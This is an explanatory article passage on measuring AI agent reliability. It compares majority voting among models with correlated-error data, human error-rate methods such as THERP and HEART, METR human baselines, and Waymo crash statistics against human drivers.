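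The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy in the prompt leaves exactly one right move at every step. Software can tell whether two answers match, and the researchers knew the correct moves, so they could measure each model's error rate in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, and they left making the plan to later work. In preliminary experiments, a version that also votes on how to split up a problem did well at multiplying five- and six-digit numbers.

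One move in MAKER's long run needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers that the paper reprints, the model read a stack of disks from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. But the two answers gave different positions after the move, so MAKER counted them separately. If they had matched completely, their votes would have been combined, giving the right answer stronger competition.

Voting works less well when a few steps are much harder than the rest. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a lead of three votes was not enough for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with such steps. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on a step and one wrong answer gets 60%, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time.

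### Separately written programs

Software engineers tried voting long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The teams don't share code, so one might expect their programs to fail on different inputs.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, running 27 versions on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. Joint failures were far more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

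Butler and Finelli accept that physical hardware faults are independent if engineers put the computers in separate enclosures with separate power supplies and shield them from one another. But these measures don't stop two programmers from misunderstanding the same difficult case.

They also argue that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if two of them actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Ruling out joint failures at the required rate would take as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

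MAKER had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Before the full run, the team ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would produce only 0.01 such moves on average, so the test could reveal only a very strong correlation. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two of the full run's million moves. The actual number was much higher when the team kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors.

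### The beta-factor model

Hardware engineers allow for common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables every pump in a basement. In the beta-factor model, a share β (beta) of each part's failures comes from causes that affect all the parts at once. The rest are independent. A voting system therefore fails with a probability of about

βp + M((1 − β)p)

where M is the majority-vote formula. More voters reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged.

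Suppose each voter has a 5% error rate and all the voters share a tenth of those errors. The shared errors alone cause 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 failures per action, or 5,000 DPMO.

| Voters | DPMO if all errors are independent | DPMO if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 7,250 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 1,158 | 5,850 |
| 9 | 33 | 5,020 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 5,000 |

Going from one voter to five removes most of the errors, but going from five to 13 hardly helps. For 13 voters to reach 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), they could share no more than about one in 20,000 of their errors.

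Patel and colleagues include a formula of the same form, with the correlation between voters' errors in place of β. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that correlation, their formula gives about 4,000 DPMO, more than 1,000 times their headline figure. Because of an algebra mistake, they nevertheless conclude that such a system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The correct limit for 13 voters is about 0.00005.

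*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same minimum, correlation times error rate, for shared errors that affect every voter. But *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough vote still finds the right answer, even when errors are correlated, if each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong in every situation. Correlation then only increases the number of voters needed. When a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, errors remain however many models vote, so an owner needs to know how many of an agent's tasks are ones where this happens.

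### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
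| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. When a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a larger share of their mistakes may be the same.

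Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ (rho) into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

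For nine voters, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

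Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. But differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. A different task, choosing the better of two responses, also gave about two effective voters.

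Two other studies found little or no benefit from voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading predictions whose correctness had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

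Running one model several times may add even less. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes using models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people. Five runs were no more accurate than one by the study's main measure, because repetition doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

These studies mostly cover questions with a single answer rather than agents' actions, and many of the models they test are older than those of late 2026. The correlations vary widely, from about 0.08 in the Six Sigma Agent to 0.96 in the trading study. An owner therefore has to measure β on the agent's own tasks instead of taking it from another study.

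### Where voting helps

Voting helps most when the steps are short, the possible answers are few and each voter is usually right. Extracting an invoice total fits this description, but writing a program fits it poorly because two correct programs rarely look alike. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on a programming benchmark and 0.5 points on a benchmark of function calls, where a model must choose the right tool and settings.

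If software can check an answer, checking is better than voting. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at a program, each with a 5% chance of failure, and a reliable test recognizes a correct one. The system fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens 125 times per million. A majority vote among the three would be wrong 7,250 times per million. If the attempts share a tenth of their errors, all three fail about 5,100 times per million, but the system can detect these failures with the test and pass the job to a person. A vote gives no warning when all the voters make the same mistake.

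A divided vote can still be a useful warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, five models split 3–2 on whether a security problem was critical, which prompted a person to review it. An owner can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose thresholds that account for shared errors and how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, a company might require all five voters to approve a large payment but only three to flag it for review. Requiring more votes for approval stops more bad payments but also delays more good ones.

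Different models are usually better voters than copies of one model, though adding weak models can make a panel worse than its best member alone. The owner should compare the panel with its best member before paying for the others. Five voters take about five times as many model calls as one, and 13 voters on each step of a 50-step task take 650. Patel and colleagues report that running five models in parallel takes about 47% longer than running one, because the system waits for the slowest. They still claim that this costs 80% less than using expensive reasoning models, because their voters are cheap.

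### What voting can't repair

A wrong specification misleads every voter. If a company gives five agents an outdated refund policy, all five may apply it correctly and approve a refund the company no longer offers. A false entry in a shared database or a malicious instruction in a document can do the same. Using models from different companies doesn't help if they all receive the same wrong information.

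The planner and the vote counter can also fail. If the planner leaves out a tax check, the voters may do every listed action correctly and still produce a wrong invoice. In the Six Sigma Agent, one language model makes the final choice within the winning group. If the software groups a right answer with a wrong one because they look similar, and the model picks the wrong one, the result is wrong. Engineers usually keep hardware voters simple because a voter's mistake can make the final result wrong. A separate guard can still catch some of these mistakes.

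Voting also has to take place before an action. If five agents each issue a refund, the customer gets five refunds. The agents should send only proposals to the voter, and a separate program should carry out the winning proposal once. A long task needs a vote before each action that people can't easily undo. A vote at the end can reveal that an agent deleted the wrong database, but people would still need a backup to restore it.

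## Human error rates as the yardstick

Companies give agents many jobs that people used to do. Safety engineers have estimated the probability of human error for decades, so a company can compare an agent with the person it replaces instead of with a valve or a flight computer.

### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes at a given task. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, all methods of doing this are based on two principles: any task has some probability of failure even in the best conditions, and worse conditions raise that probability.

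The best-known method for nuclear plants is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst divides a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for stress and other conditions, and gives credit for the chance that someone will catch the mistake. The final edition of 1983 has values such as these:

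- skipping an item on a short checklist while ticking off each one: 0.001
- skipping an item in a long written procedure without ticking them off: 0.01
- missing a colleague's error when checking routine work against written instructions: 0.1

A heavy workload doubles an experienced worker's error probability on step-by-step tasks. For a worker who follows a long procedure without ticking off the items, this raises the probability of skipping a given item from 0.01 to 0.02. If a second person checks the work and misses one error in ten, the probability that the worker skips the item and the checker misses it is 0.002.

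That credit assumes an independent checker. If the checker tends to trust the first worker, THERP raises the probability of a miss from *N* to (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence and to 1 for complete dependence. With high dependence, the checker misses 55% of errors instead of 10%, and the final probability of an uncaught error is 0.011.

### A HEART calculation

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use because it treats a whole task at once. The psychologist Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. It has nine types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and the table gives six of them.

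| Type of task | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, practiced, quick task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
| Restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
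| Completely familiar routine task, with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |

HEART also lists 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation or 11 for a shortage of time. The analyst judges how fully each condition applies, as a proportion from 0 to 1, and calculates

error probability = nominal value × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × …

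with one bracket for each condition.

Suppose a technician follows a written procedure to return a pump to service after maintenance, a task with a nominal error probability of 0.003. The technician is short of time, which has a multiplier of 11, and the analyst sets the proportion at 0.4, so the first bracket is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The labels on the panel also partly disagree with the procedure. With a multiplier of 3 and a proportion of 0.5, the second bracket is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The error probability is therefore 0.003 × 5 × 2, or 0.03.

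The multiplier of 3 for inconsistent displays and procedures was revised from 1.2, which would have given 0.0165. An analyst who used 1.2 and also set the proportion for time pressure at 0.2 instead of 0.4 would get 0.0099, a third of the first result for the same technician and pump.

### How thin the data are

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and other sources for evidence on the multipliers. Only 180 papers had usable error counts, at least ten people in each condition, and participants who resembled working adults. The multiplier for having too many people on a team rests on three studies, one of them about learners taking a driving test with another learner in the car.

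Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence. They are confident about which conditions matter but much less confident about how much each one matters. Williams invented the method, so the review was not independent.

Data on human error are most lacking for bad decisions. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) explain in *INTENT* that risk assessments for industrial plants usually left these errors out, because analysts found them hard to anticipate and couldn't estimate them from existing data. Many of an agent's failures are bad decisions, such as approving a refund that the policy forbids. Human error rates are best established for slips like skipping a line or turning the wrong switch, which agents' owners probably worry about less.

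### Why plants can run on fallible operators

These estimates are uncertain, but trained people doing routine work in reasonable conditions make a mistake perhaps once in every 100 to 1,000 actions. Nuclear plants and airliners meet far stricter targets because other people and equipment catch most of those mistakes.

The technician with the pump errs with probability 0.03. Suppose an independent checker misses one error in ten, and an interlock that stops the pump from starting with a closed valve fails one time in 100. The probability that the job causes damage is then 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. If technicians do this job once a month, they can expect damage about once in 2,800 years.

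The interlock works the same way whether a person or an agent left the valve closed. An agent with a 3% error rate could do this job without adding risk if the checker catches its errors as often as a person's errors.

The best agents may already be within the human range for single actions. GPT-6 Astra fails on an estimated 5% of one-hour tasks. If such a task takes 50 steps and the step formula holds, the agent leaves about one uncorrected error per 1,000 steps. The comparison is rough because HEART and THERP describe industrial work, while METR's tasks are mostly software.

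### Human success on the same tasks

The argument for using human error rates as the yardstick is that people will do the work if an agent doesn't. Suppose clerks get 3% of a company's 30,000 monthly refunds wrong and an agent would get 2% wrong. If the company waits for an agent with a 0.1% failure rate, it accepts 300 extra mistakes a month in the meantime. It already has procedures for finding and correcting such mistakes, because its clerks make them. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

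METR's standard time horizons use a fixed success rate, such as 50%, but METR also recorded how often people succeeded at its tasks. One proposal is a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an agent succeeds more often than people do.

METR's curve for people has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope β of about 0.56. GPT-5's curve has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, so its success rate starts higher but falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours. The last column of the table assumes that better-motivated people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%.

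| Task length | GPT-5 | People, METR's data | People, stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 57% | 74% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 22% | 50% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was already more reliable than people on tasks of up to half a working day, though it failed on a third of one-hour tasks. An owner who insisted on 99% success from an agent would be demanding a rate that METR's human participants did not reach even on four-minute tasks.

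The result depends heavily on the human data. METR considers its human success rates weak because the participants had too little incentive to keep trying. With the stronger human baseline, GPT-5's curve crosses the human curve at about 28 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

The measure can be very unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the human one, so the two curves hardly converge, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. With the stronger baseline, its horizon was 36 minutes. The change also put it behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon fell from 440 minutes to 39. The proposal concludes that METR needs better human data before anyone can say when agents will match people.

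### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have far better data on both the machines and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

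| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

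The cyclist figure comes from only three Waymo crashes, so it could mean anything from a large improvement to a large deterioration.

Much of the work went into making the Waymo and human crash counts comparable. US rules required Waymo to report even scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers read each Waymo report and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 of 372 driverless crashes. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate instead of a third of it.

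Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark.

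Fatal crash rates are harder to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. By the calculation for failure-free tests, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Any fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise that number. Waymo doesn't yet report a comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

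According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage. A list of an AI agent's incidents is just as hard to interpret without the number of tasks it attempted.

### Which people to compare with

Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average doesn't make a driverless car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls human driving an unacceptable standard, since public transit is much safer than human-driven or driverless cars.

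Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the safety of today's roads. It would also like a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

Insurance claims provide a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Using a stronger baseline made much less difference here than it did for GPT-5, whose human-relative horizon fell by about nine-tenths.

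### Mistakes people wouldn't make

A machine and a person can have the same error rate but make very different errors. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort driverless cars' crashes by type and compared the mix with that of human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless cars' crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human drivers' crashes, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead.

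These differences favor the cars, but crash statistics leave out some of their mistakes. Streetsblog lists cases of driverless taxis passing school buses, blocking emergency vehicles and parking in bike lanes.

Agents could also make unfamiliar mistakes that get past checks designed to catch human errors. An accountant reviewing clerks' work may look for swapped digits and missing signatures, but an agent's invoice may have neither problem and still name the wrong supplier. THERP's estimate that a checker misses one error in ten may not hold for such mistakes, and a higher miss rate could cancel the benefit of agents making fewer errors.

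An agent's owner could compare the agent's error rate with the human rate separately for each kind of mistake, such as wrong amounts, wrong recipients and broken rules. The count should cover the errors that remain after review. Waymo's peer-reviewed study compared its cars with human drivers in this way for 11 types of crash and found no statistically significant increase in any of them.

### Shared faults, volume and liability

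Human clerks mostly make mistakes independently, but copies of an agent share the same faults, so one misreading of a new refund policy can affect every refund the policy covers on the same day. A single incident can also halt a whole fleet. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, stopped all driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck.

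A developer can correct a shared fault in every copy of an agent at once, while a company has to retrain its clerks one by one. But a long record of low error rates is weak evidence about a fault that appears once and affects every copy, so a target based on human error rates also needs a separate limit on the damage one fault can do.

Volume and speed matter too. A clerk who handles 50 refunds a day and gets 1% wrong makes one mistake every two days. An agent that handles 5,000 a day and gets 0.5% wrong makes 25 mistakes a day, possibly before anyone has looked at the first. The 100 clerks needed to handle the same number would make 50. The agent causes more mistakes in total only if its low cost leads the company to process more than twice as many refunds.

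Critics of driverless taxis raise the same point about extra traffic. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. Waymo answers that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. Waymo understates its case, because with an 82% lower injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times as many miles as they replaced to cancel that benefit.

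Finally, a careless driver can lose a license and a negligent accountant can lose a job, but an agent faces no such penalty. Supporters of the human yardstick can answer that the measured human error rate already reflects any extra care people take because they fear punishment, and that the company operating the agent can be liable instead. The insurance data show that people do claim for damage involving driverless cars. Liability protects a customer only if the company accepts responsibility for the agent's mistakes and can pay for them.

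### Measuring the people an agent replaces

Few companies know their employees' error rates as precisely as road authorities know drivers'. An owner can measure them by randomly assigning tasks from the same queue to people and the agent, then having reviewers grade the results without knowing who did the work. The owner needs about 3,800 tasks from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per task, grading takes more than 600 hours.
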